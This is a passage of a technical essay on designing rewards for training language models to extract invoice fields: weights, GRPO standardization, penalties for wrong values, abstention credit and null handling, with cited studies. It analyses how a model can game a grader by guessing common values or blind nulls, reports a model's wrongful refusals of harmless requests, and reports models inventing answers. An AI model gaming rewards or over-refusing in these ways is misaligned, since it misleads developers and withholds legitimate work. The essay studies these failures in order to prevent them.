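Their full method, AnchorCredit, also assigns credit to the reasoning. It measures how strongly the model's attention links each value to each earlier sentence, and gives a sentence the advantage of the fields most closely linked to it. The error on weight fell to 25.1% and on dimensions to 19.7%. Foldability F1 rose to 91.3, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the average gains fell from 5.7 to 2.3 points on weight and from 2.8 to 1.1 points on dimensions. In a separate test, the model filled in the details of a user's request from a conversation, and the share of cases with every detail right rose from 75.3% to 81.3%. The extra pass that measures attention took about 13% of each training step.

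Zhai and colleagues find the relevant tokens by replaying each output with a hint, such as the correct query for a database question. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most when the hint is present get more of the credit or blame. On an invoice, the hint could be the gold currency. Across six sets of database questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% with GRPO, 71.6% with separate standardization and 73.2% with the replay method. In a test closer to a long record, where each prompt set five to 13 separate requirements, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1%, 61.4% and 62.5% with the same three methods, in the same order.

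*P2TPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to reading whole pages, linking each block's score to the tokens that produced it. None of these methods can favour a value that no sample contains. But when every sample for a euro invoice contains USD, giving the USD tokens only the advantage for the currency field would at least stop them from gaining credit for a correct total.

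## Weights on fields, values and training examples

A developer can also make some correct answers worth more than others by weighting fields, values or training examples. These three kinds of weight affect a guessing model differently.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field weight | The score on one field, on every invoice | The total counts four times as much as the currency |
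| Value weight | The credit for a correct answer, according to the gold value | A correct "true" for tax exempt earns 10 and a correct "false" earns 1.11 |
| Example weight | The reward for the whole record, or how often the invoice appears in training | An invoice in euros counts six times |

### Field weights

With field weights, the reward is the weighted average of the field scores. If the invoice total has a weight of 4 and the other four fields have a weight of 1, the constant record earns

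(0.85 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.375

instead of 0.60. But guessing is still the best policy on any field the model can't read. Every possible currency has the same weight, so the likeliest one still earns the most. Null has that weight too, so the break-even confidence does not move.

The new weights also raise the reward of a model that reads only the total and fills in common values elsewhere, from 0.80 to 0.875. Learning to read every currency correctly would add 0.15 / 8, or about 0.019, to the average reward, compared with 0.03 under equal weights. Moving the weight of 4 to the currency raises the constant record's reward to 0.69, but it also raises the gain from reading the currency to 0.075. A low score for the constant record therefore doesn't mean that the model has much to gain from reading a particular field.

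### When field weights change the answer

Field weights matter when a length limit leaves the model room to work out only one difficult field. It should choose the field with the largest product of weight and expected gain in accuracy. For example, extra reasoning might raise accuracy on the payment terms from 70% to 98%, or on the total from 75% to 90%. The payment terms are the better choice if the weights are equal, but not if the total has four times the weight.

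Field weights also matter when the value of one field restricts another. The blurred invoice in the earlier example could come from four suppliers, each with its own currency and payment terms. If the schema accepts only combinations that a real supplier uses, the model can no longer answer euros with net 30. With equal weights, the best remaining record is pounds with net 30. Once the currency's weight is more than 1.25 times that of the terms, the two euro records score higher.

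Finally, the fields share one training signal, and under GRPO a field's influence on the advantage depends on its weight and on how much its score varies within the group. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains models on two rewards, explains that the reward with the larger standard deviation dominates, in proportion to the ratio of the two standard deviations. A field that is right in half of the samples has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that is right in an eighth of them has 0.33. The harder field therefore needs about 1.5 times the weight to have the same influence.

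If only one field's score varies across the eight samples, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that field's weight. A low-weight field can therefore produce full-sized advantages when all eight samples get the total wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a severe case in which language-model agents were trained with a small extra reward for predictions at each step. In groups where every attempt failed, standardization stretched tiny differences in that reward to full size, and training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold range.

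### Easy rewards and small weights

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by standardizing each component before applying the weights, so the weights act on scores of the same scale. They also tested whether such weights make a model put a harder goal first, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and an easier one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

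Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 points under either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes the easier reward regardless of the weight the developer assigns.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length reward's weight then steadily relaxed the length limit.

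An invoice grader could similarly give credit for the other four fields only when the total is right. The constant record would then earn nothing. But a model that read the total and guessed the rest would still earn 0.80, so this condition mainly rewards reading the total. Making credit depend on a harder field would require more of the model, but if the model rarely got that field right, most groups would earn no credit at all, as with all-or-nothing scoring.

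### Value weights

The usual weight for a value is 1 divided by its base rate. If 85% of invoices are in USD, a model that always answers "USD" earns 0.85 × (1 / 0.85) = 1 on average, as does any other constant answer that is sometimes correct. Dividing the average credit by the number of possible values gives the average of the accuracies for each value, which can also be used to detect a model that always writes USD.

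For a given document, let p_v be the probability that value v is correct and u_v the weight on that value. The average credit for answering v is p_v × u_v, so the best answer is the value with the largest product. If the weights are inverse base rates, the model picks the value with the largest p_v / b_v, where b_v is the base rate of v. This is the value whose probability the document has raised by the largest factor, which may not be the most likely value.

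Suppose a document makes "tax exempt: true" 20% likely, against a base rate of 10%. Then "true" earns 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0 on average and "false" earns 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89. The model should answer "true", although that answer is wrong four times out of five. For any field with two values, the rule is

p / b > (1 − p) / (1 − b), which simplifies to p > b

The model should therefore answer "true" whenever the document makes "true" more likely than average. More generally, if a correct "true" earns u times as much credit as a correct "false", the model should answer "true" when its probability is above 1 / (1 + u). A weight of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a weight of 3 gives 25%.

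Researchers use the same rule for classification with rare classes. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes how to minimize the average error per class by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from the model's score for that class. This is equivalent to dividing p by b.

Weights on values can reward a model for using evidence in the document where unweighted per-field credit rewards always giving the most common answer. Suppose that 10% of invoices are tax-exempt, and that a phrase about tax exemption appears on 80% of those and, for other reasons, on 20% of the rest. Under per-field credit, always answering "false" scores 0.90, while answering "true" whenever the phrase appears scores only 0.80. If each value is weighted by the inverse of its base rate, the two policies score 1.0 and 1.6. The second policy finds 80% of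 the exempt invoices, but 69% of its "true" answers are wrong. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed exemption is than a false one.

If the model can't tell the values apart, weights only change which guess it makes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) shows this for a search over harnesses (the instructions and code around a model), with the model itself unchanged. On one of its tasks, a search for the highest accuracy left a small model finding 0.9% of the rare cases and 99.3% of the common ones. A search with a balanced objective raised the rate for rare cases by 42.8 points and lowered the rate for common ones by 37.8. The two rates then averaged about 52.6%, barely better than the 50% for a constant answer.

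### When GRPO cancels the weight

GRPO can remove the effect of a value weight. All the samples for one invoice share the same gold value, so in a grader with a single field, the weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a factor scales the standard deviation as much as the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight still has an effect if the division is left out.

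*FireScope* (2025) appears to contain an example. It uses GRPO to train a model to rate wildfire risk from 0 to 9 based on satellite images and climate data. To compensate for class imbalance, it multiplies the reward by a weight that is larger for rarer gold ratings. But the weight cancels out in the paper's own formula for the advantage.

In a record with several fields, a value weight keeps some of its effect because it makes one field count for more than the others on that invoice. When only the currency varies, the division again cancels the weight. In the earlier example of a model that writes EUR at random, the pushes against EUR would still be as strong as the pushes towards it and 5.7 times as frequent. Without the division, the push towards EUR on a euro invoice would be 5.7 times as strong. This would balance the more frequent pushes against EUR, so it would no longer tend to disappear.

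A weight tied to the model's answer, by contrast, differs between samples and doesn't cancel. *GRPO-RM* (2025), which trains models to label the pixels of an image, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for the "background" label because so many pixels belong to it. On invoices, a grader could apply a mild weight by subtracting 0.2 whenever the model answers "false" for tax exempt. The model should then answer "true" when the probability of "true" is above 40%, instead of 50%.

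### Example weights and resampling

When a record has one field, weighting each invoice by the inverse base rate of its gold value is equivalent to using value weights. Resampling, which shows invoices with rare values more often, has the same average effect. It works under GRPO because it changes the number of groups, not the size of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues resampled hospital records by using class-balanced batches.

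OpenAI advises balancing skewed data or giving rare cases more weight, but it doesn't say how to set the weights. Its Python graders can read each row's gold values, so a developer could program different weights for different values. Grades run from 0 to 1, so a correct "true" might score 1 and a correct "false" 0.11. However, OpenAI describes the update only as a policy gradient, so it's unclear whether such weights would cancel out. Balancing the data is safer, although a model that always gives the same answer to a balanced yes-or-no field is still right half the time.

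Balancing is harder for whole records. Suppose all the exempt invoices are in dollars and 95% of them have net 30 terms. If the developer resamples until half of the invoices are exempt, the share in dollars rises from 85% to 92% and the share with net 30 from 70% to 81%. Both fields become easier to guess, so the constant record's reward falls only from 0.60 to about 0.56. An example weight has the same side effect, because it applies to every field on the invoice. A value weight on the tax field alone leaves the other base rates unchanged.

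Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM2*, tested weights on an extraction task with several labels per document. The model reads a patient's message and lists communication codes, more specific sub-codes and the supporting text. They used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, instead of reinforcement learning with a grader. They weighted each message by its rarest code. Separately, they weighted tokens by field, using 2 for codes, 3 for sub-codes and 1.5 for supporting text.

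For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average F1 was 72.7 without weights, 74.7 with the example weights and 75.4 with the token weights. Both weighted scores were below the 77.9 the model had reached after supervised fine-tuning. A separate term that stops the model from losing confidence in correct outputs raised the score to 78.8, and all three together reached 80.8. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the modest gain from example weights to messages carrying several labels.

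### DISCO

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, tested example weights under GRPO. They trained small models on 4,000 prompts drawn from mathematics, factual questions, science questions and film reviews. In each skewed training set, one of these four domains supplied 75% of the prompts and the others about 8% each. In an initial test with GRPO, skew lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by less than a point, from 46.7% with balanced training data to between 45.8% and 46.4%.

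DISCO multiplies a prompt's rewards by two weights and leaves out the division by the standard deviation so that the weights survive. The first depends on the domain's share of the prompts, p_d, and the researchers compared three versions:

- log(1 + 1/p_d), which gives a rare domain about 3 times the weight of the common one in these data sets;
- the square of that logarithm, which gives it about 9 times the weight;
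- 1/p_d, which also gives it about 9 times the weight.

The mildest version did best, by an average of about 1 point across three models. The second weight is 1 divided by the share of the group's answers that are correct, so prompts the model usually gets wrong count more.

DISCO had the highest average accuracy on five of six models. It beat GRPO by 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.3 to 1.7 points on the other four of these. Some of the gain on rare domains came with lower accuracy on the common one. When most of the prompts were about mathematics, Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 58.9% to 55.2%. Its accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6% when most of the prompts were factual questions.

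The researchers also tested each weight separately on three models:

| Model | GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 46.2% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 65.0% | 65.0% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

The domain weight alone made almost no difference on two of the models, so these results give little support to weighting by frequency on its own.

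Unlike a value weight, a domain weight doesn't change the best answer to any prompt, because the domain is identifiable from the prompt and the weight is the same whatever the correct answer is. The equivalent for invoices is to weight by supplier or document type. This would direct more training to unusual suppliers without teaching the model to answer "true" at 20% confidence.

The difficulty weight may be the more useful one for rare values. In the earlier example of a model that writes EUR at random on data with 15% euro invoices, GRPO would push the share of EUR answers towards zero. With the difficulty weight and no division by the standard deviation, the pushes balance when EUR makes up about 5% of answers for groups of eight, and close to 15% for very large groups. The model would still write USD most of the time, but it would keep producing some EUR answers that training can reinforce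 if it starts to read the invoices. This is only a calculation, as DISCO's experiments did not involve extraction.

### When deployment data are not balanced

A model trained on balanced data learns base rates that don't match those in real use. For the invoice with a 20% chance of being exempt, a model trained on half exempt invoices would estimate the chance at 69% and answer "true", as it would with value weights.

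*TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a classifier that detects unsafe prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, one fine-tuned on data with the natural 7% share of unsafe prompts and the other on balanced data. On 133 unsafe and 532 safe test prompts, the balanced version caught 128 unsafe ones and the natural version 125, but the balanced version raised five false alarms and the natural version one. At these rates, if 7% of prompts in use are unsafe, about 11% of the balanced version's alarms would be false, compared with about 3% of the natural version's. The counts are small, and the balanced set had only 2,336 examples, against 16,267 in the natural set, so the difference may not be due to balance alone.

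Resampling did more harm in *TAP* (2026), which trains a language model to choose between actions such as answering, asking for clarification and treating a request as unsafe. The model wrongly refused harmless requests at a rate of 0.21 on one test, which the paper attributes to class-balanced sampling. A separate classifier that used class weights without oversampling did not show the same increase in wrongful refusals.

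A developer who knows how common each value is in use can correct the model's probabilities afterwards. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) multiplies each probability by the value's share in use, divides by the model's own average probability for that value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the tax-exempt field, the 69% for "true" becomes 0.69 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.14 and the 31% for "false" becomes 0.31 × 0.90 / 0.50 = 0.56. Rescaling these returns "true" to its original 20%.

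This correction needs reliable probabilities for each value, and these are harder to get from a model tuned with GRPO. The reward depends only on the value the model writes, so training pushes the model to always give the answer with the highest expected reward, even when it is uncertain. If the model also reasons before writing the record, the probability of the final token mostly reflects a choice it has already made. For such a model, it is safer to keep the training data close to the deployment mix and to use value weights only where missing a rare value is worse than wrongly reporting one.

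## Penalties for wrong values

Weights make some correct answers worth more than others, but a wrong answer still earns no points. A developer can also subtract points for wrong values and let the model abstain by answering "cannot tell" for zero points. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only if the guess is likely enough to be right.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct value earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong value loses λ. A value with confidence p earns on average

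p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score for answering, p − λ(1 − p), is greater than 0 when p is above the break-even confidence, λ / (1 + λ). To make the model answer only above some confidence t, the developer sets the penalty to λ = t / (1 − t).

| Penalty λ | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

For example, the last digit of a smudged order number might be a 3 (60% likely) or an 8 (40%). When the penalty λ is 1, writing the 3 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. When λ is 3, the same answer loses 0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

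Small penalties may have no effect. In a field with two possible values, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining can score higher than guessing only if the penalty λ is greater than 1. With four possible currencies, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so λ has to be greater than 1/3.

### Where the rule comes from

Pattern recognition researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best policy for a system that may refuse to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule in terms of penalties. If the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. When c is 0.2, that threshold is 80%, which corresponds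 to a λ of 4. The paper adds that the system doesn't need an exact probability. It would answer at either 88% or 96%, so a model only has to learn whether its probability is above the threshold.

Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades, a practice called formula scoring. On a question with m options, a wrong answer loses 1/(m − 1) points and an omitted one scores 0. The break-even confidence is then 1/m, the chance that a random pick is right. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, conclude that a test taker who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting. They endorse simply counting right answers, partly because this method is more robust when test takers have different motives or misjudge their own uncertainty.

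The exam penalty also assumes that a guesser has no reason to prefer one option. With four currencies, the penalty would be 1/3, and a random pick would break even. But a model that always writes USD would earn 0.85 − 0.15/3 = 0.80, close to the 0.85 it earns without a penalty. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) list three conditions under which the correction works for a given person. The person must guess only between equally likely options, hold no false beliefs about any question, and get an observed score equal to the expected one. They thought such cases very rare.

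Massengill and Shuford also rejected the common view that students can't guess on fill-in-the-blank tests. A student who can think of a few possible answers can choose among them, as on a multiple-choice test. The model that had to pick an order number from three reference numbers was in the same position.

In tests that check how often language models make things up, researchers had already penalized mistakes, mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, want mainstream tests to penalize mistakes too, and to say so openly. They argue that models go on making up plausible answers partly because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under their proposal, each question would give a confidence target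 t, together with the penalty t / (1 − t) for a mistake. Their suggested targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the second, but its formula gives 3.)

Some exams, including India's JEE and the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, state their penalties in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want tests for models to do the same because, when the penalty is unstated, no model that makes mistakes can be best under every penalty. Heavier penalties favor models that answer more cautiously. A model could adjust its caution if the instructions stated the penalty.

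Without a stated confidence threshold, the outcome depends on the model's existing habits. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from its output probabilities and let it abstain without naming a threshold. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which would be the break-even point for a penalty of 3.3. A model with that threshold would still write USD on an invoice it couldn't read, because 85% is above 77%.

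### A penalty without an abstention option

If the schema gives the model no way to abstain, every answer is either right or wrong. Let s be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The field's score is then

s − λ(1 − s) = (1 + λ)s − λ

The final −λ is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect which answer is best. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a field weight of 1 + λ. A penalty of 5.7 on the currency gives it a weight of 6.7, and USD is still the best answer on an illegible invoice.

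If the penalty is the same for every field, it also has no effect on GRPO. The earlier group of four outputs for the sample invoice had rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. A penalty of 1 changes these to 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the advantages are still about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The developer would see the constant record's reward fall from 0.60 to 0.20, but training would not change.

If a wrong null also loses λ, allowing null makes no difference, because null is one more value that can be right or wrong, and a filled value is still better when p > q. If only wrong filled values lose points, the model can use null to abstain without risking a penalty, and nobody can tell from the record whether the invoice has no order number or the model failed to find it.

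### How large the penalty must be

A blind guess at a common value with base rate b scores less on average than abstaining, which scores 0, when the penalty λ is greater than b / (1 − b), the odds that the value is right. The table shows these odds for the example invoices and the average score of a blind guess under three penalties.

| Field and common value | Base rate | Break-even penalty | Guess at λ = 1 | Guess at λ = 3 | Guess at λ = 9 |
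|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency: USD | 85% | 5.7 | +0.70 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| Payment terms: net 30 | 70% | 2.3 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Tax exempt: false | 90% | 9 | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Order number: null | 55% | 1.2 | +0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |

With a penalty of 1, a mistake cancels out a correct answer, but any value with a base rate above 50% is still worth guessing. A model that abstained on the total and guessed the other four fields would average 0.40 per record without reading anything. With a penalty of 3, guessing the terms and the order number would no longer be worthwhile, but writing "USD" and "false" every time still would. Only a penalty above 9 makes all four guesses lose credit on average.

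With such a high penalty on every field, a model that is 85% sure of an order number on a poor scan should abstain, and a clerk then has to look up a number that the model had probably read correctly. The developer can avoid this by setting each field's penalty just above that field's break-even point. In classification, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly proposes a separate threshold for each class, but its reason is that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

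Setting the penalty by the value the model writes can reward a less likely answer. A wrong "USD" would lose 5.7, and a wrong "EUR" only 0.11 if 10% of invoices were in euros. If a document makes dollars 80% likely and euros 20%, "USD" would lose 0.33 on average and "EUR" would gain 0.11, so the model would score higher by writing "EUR". Weighting values by the inverse of their base rates has the same fault.

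### Scores from 0 to 1

OpenAI's graders return a grade between 0 and 1, so scores cannot be negative. To fit this range, the developer can add λ to all three scores and divide the results by 1 + λ, which does not change the break-even confidence.

| Outcome | With a penalty | From 0 to 1 | Example, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.75 |
| Wrong value | −λ | 0 | 0 |

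The credit for abstaining now equals the break-even confidence. Massengill and Shuford made the same conversion for exams, where the omission credit becomes 1/m under formula scoring. They preferred a credit above 0.5, so that students would omit any question where no answer was more likely right than wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold τ of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

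Replacing negative rewards with 0 would not work, because the penalty could then fail to deter guessing. Suppose λ is 9 and the model has read the invoice total but none of the other four fields. If it abstains on those four, the record averages 1/5 = 0.20. If it also guesses USD, with an 85% chance of being right, the record averages 0.40 when the guess is right and −1.60 when it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.10, so abstaining is better. With negative rewards replaced with 0, the expected reward for guessing is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, which is higher than the 0.20 for abstaining.

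When every field has the same λ, GRPO gives the same advantages on all three scales. When λ varies by field, the advantages depend on the scale. On the scale with a penalty, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 + λ, which is 10 for the tax field and 3.3 for the payment terms, so the tax field would count about three times as much. On the 0-to-1 scale, the gap is the same for every field, and the developer can set field weights separately.

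One natural choice is to set the credit for abstaining on each field to that field's base rate. Abstaining on the currency then earns 0.85, the same as always guessing "USD" earns on average. A correct currency earns 0.15 more than an abstention, and a wrong one earns 0.85 less. Dividing both differences by 0.15 gives +1 and −5.7, the skill scores of a single answer measured against the constant guess. This corrects the reward for chance and, unlike rescaling the record's total, can change what GRPO teaches, because abstentions now get their own score.

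A record that abstains on every field then earns the average of the base rates, 0.60, the same as the constant record. A developer who sees an average reward of 0.60 therefore can't tell whether the model is guessing or abstaining on every field.

If the credit for abstaining equals the base rate, a blind guess earns the same as an abstention, so the credit has to be slightly higher to discourage guessing. The base rate is also an estimate. If 85 of 100 sampled invoices are in dollars, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, which puts the break-even penalty between about 3.3 and 9.8.

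The other weak point is the invoice total. Its base rate is 0, so abstaining would earn nothing and inventing a total would carry no risk. A minimum credit of 0.5 for abstaining on any field would fix this and raise the reward for a record that abstains everywhere to 0.70.

### Setting the penalty from real costs

Base rates show which penalty stops a blind guess, but a company may care more about what mistakes cost. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes three costs, for a correct prediction, a wrong one and a refusal, with the refusal in between. If a correct value costs nothing, answering is cheaper when

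p > 1 − (cost of review) / (cost of an error)

In the next table, a clerk's review of a field the model left blank costs $2. The error costs are invented and represent the average expense of a wrong ledger entry, including the time to find and correct it.

| Field | Cost of an error | Break-even confidence | Penalty λ | Cheaper without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | $40 | 95% | 19 | Abstain |
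| Payment terms | $5 | 60% | 1.5 | Guess net 30 |
| Tax exempt | $10 | 80% | 4 | Guess false |
| Order number | $8 | 75% | 3 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues think that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company that processes its own invoices knows its application and can estimate the harm at least roughly. If it uses the records for both payments and spending reports, each use calls for a different penalty. It could then train one model with the confidence target in the prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to do.

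The formula simplifies the costs. A clerk who has already opened an invoice to check the currency can check the payment terms for much less than $2, so the second abstention in a record costs less than the first. The formula also assigns the same cost to every mistake in a field, although a total that is off by one cent does less damage than one with a misplaced decimal point. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme doesn't distinguish between errors of different sizes either.

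The rule also assumes that p is accurate. The survey warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the confidence scores are only estimates. If the model is right about 80% of a group of blurred order numbers but treats them as 95% certain, then with a penalty of 9 it would answer and lose 1.0 per answer on average. Training with the penalty should push against this, because the grader scores actual results rather than the model's confidence. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unlikely to be right, without ensuring that it can estimate how likely it is to be right.

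### When a 90% guess is good enough

A guess with a 90% chance of being right can be more useful than a blank. With the invented costs above, this is true of the tax field, because writing "false" without reading the invoice costs $1 on average and a review costs $2. A penalty of 9 would then be too high, and the developer should use 4 and accept the guesses.

However, the company can get the same values in its ledger if the model abstains and the accounting software fills in "false" and marks the entry as a default. The company then knows which values came from an invoice, which it couldn't tell if the model had guessed, because a guessed "false" looks exactly like one that the model read. A default is also easier to change. If the company takes on many exempt suppliers and the share of "false" falls to 60%, someone can edit one setting, whereas the tuned model would keep guessing "false"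 until the company retrained it.

The 90% figure also doesn't show where the errors fall. A model that always writes "false" is wrong on every exempt invoice, so its guesses are worthless if the company needs the field to find those invoices. The average cost of an error should include the missed exemptions, which may raise the break-even confidence well above 90%.

The case for guessing is stronger when the model has some evidence. If a supplier's name suggests a charity, the model might put the chance of exemption at 40%, and a clerk could use that information. Abstaining or filling in a software default loses it. A user who needs a value in every field, for instance to total spending by category, does best with the most likely value for each document, so wrong values should carry no penalty in that case.

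With a penalty for wrong values, an answer's average score depends only on how likely it is to be right, not on how the model arrived at it. A currency code that the model read from a bad scan and a "USD" that it wrote out of habit earn the same average score if both are right 85% of the time. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the developer has to change the values on some invoices and check whether the model's answers change to match.

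## Null, missing and "cannot tell" in an extraction schema

Credit for abstaining is only useful if the record has a place for an abstention and the grader can recognize it. A model can leave a field in one of four states, shown here for the purchase order number:

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "PO-48213" | The invoice states this number |
| null | The invoice does not state an order number |
| "cannot_tell" | The model can't determine the answer |
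| No entry for the field (a missing key) | Unclear: the model may have skipped the field or stopped early |

Common conventions merge some of these states. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model that is instructed to return an empty string for any missing value. An empty order number could then mean that the invoice has none or that the model couldn't read it. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) advise that if a maintenance report says a motor overheated but not why, the cause should be recorded as unknown instead of assumed to be a cooling system failure. This discourages the model from inventing a cause, but "unknown" could also mean that the report gives a cause and the model missed it.

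Missing keys are just as ambiguous. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a data set that a language model extracted from articles on cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal powder. When the model left out a field, either the article didn't discuss it or the model had overlooked it. The researchers initially flagged every article with such a record for manual relabelling. If a related yes-or-no field was false, they assumed the omitted fields were empty.

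A grader can accidentally treat a missing field as null. The grader in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* looks up each field with Python's `get` function, which returns the equivalent of null when the key doesn't exist. An empty record would therefore earn credit for every field whose gold value is null.

### Omission and hallucination in ExtractBench

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, distinguish between a value, an explicit null and a missing key. They call it an omission when the gold record has a value and the model's record has no entry, and a hallucination when the gold value is null and the model gives a value. They separate these errors because a hallucination can put false information into a company's systems, while an omission loses true information. If the model gives an explicit null for an order number printed on an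 invoice, the value is lost too, and the record also falsely indicates that the invoice has no order number.

The benchmark contains 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, research papers and company filings, with 12,867 gold values that people checked. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid JSON that fitted the schema, and the models got 4.6% of fields right. Most of the fields scored as wrong came from company filings with a 369-field schema, for which no model produced a valid record. Without those filings, 28.0% of fields were correct. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields were correct, but these were probably the easier cases.

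Ferguson and colleagues don't report how often the models omitted or hallucinated values, so their results don't show which error was more common. The results do show why a grader shouldn't treat a failed output as a record full of nulls. In 41 of the 103 failures, the model returned nothing the grader could parse. Ferguson and colleagues score every field of a failed output as wrong and keep that output in the average.

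The providers' structured-output modes restrict a model to text that fits the schema. Using them lowered the share of valid outputs to 37%, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés.

LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, has an unrelated benchmark with the same name. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing key as null and gives credit for it when the field is blank on the document. This is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but in training it would reward a model for leaving out fields that are usually blank. According to the benchmark's description, the typical error on dense forms is the opposite, which is to invent a value for a blank field.

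### Null as a base-rate guess

On the example invoices, a model that always answers null for the order number scores 0.55 on that field without looking for a number. Its hallucination rate is zero, but it omits every order number that appears on an invoice. A developer who tracked only invented values would conclude the model was cautious.

Guessing null becomes more attractive if the grader also accepts null as an abstention. Suppose an abstention earns 0.60, just above the base rate of null. The table compares a grader that treats null and "cannot tell" as the same answer with one that separates them. The merged grader gives either answer 1 if the invoice has no order number and 0.60 if it has one. The separate grader gives null 1 if the invoice has no order number and 0 if it has one, and gives "cannot tell" 0.60 in both cases.

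| Model's behaviour | Merged grader | Separate grader |
|---|---|---|
| Always null | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Always "cannot tell" | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Reads 90% of printed numbers, gives null for the other 10% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reads 90% of printed numbers, gives "cannot tell" for the other 10% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two models correctly give null when there is no order number. When they can't read an invoice, one falsely gives null and the other gives "cannot tell". The merged grader gives both models the same reward, so it provides no incentive to choose "cannot tell" over a blind null.

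A developer testing this field with edited invoices needs to delete the order number from some and add one to others. A model that always writes null will pass every test where the number was deleted and fail every test where one was added.

The gold nulls need checking too. If a company builds its gold records from old ledger entries, some nulls may only mean that a clerk didn't type in the number. A model that reads the number correctly on those invoices scores 0, and one that guesses null scores 1.

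### Asking for answers that the document doesn't contain

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how the output format affects whether models invent answers. He gave 13 models social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes, but no text from any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which the input could not tell them. Each model answered in three formats:

- a few sentences of prose;
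- a JSON schema that allowed "insufficient_evidence" for categories and null for text and lists;
- a JSON schema with required fields for sentiment, themes and a representative reaction, and no way to abstain.

The table shows how often the models invented an answer. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Claude Opus 4.8's figures for the JSON formats, which come from 53 trials each.

| Model | Prose | Schema with an escape value | Schema with required fields |
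|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
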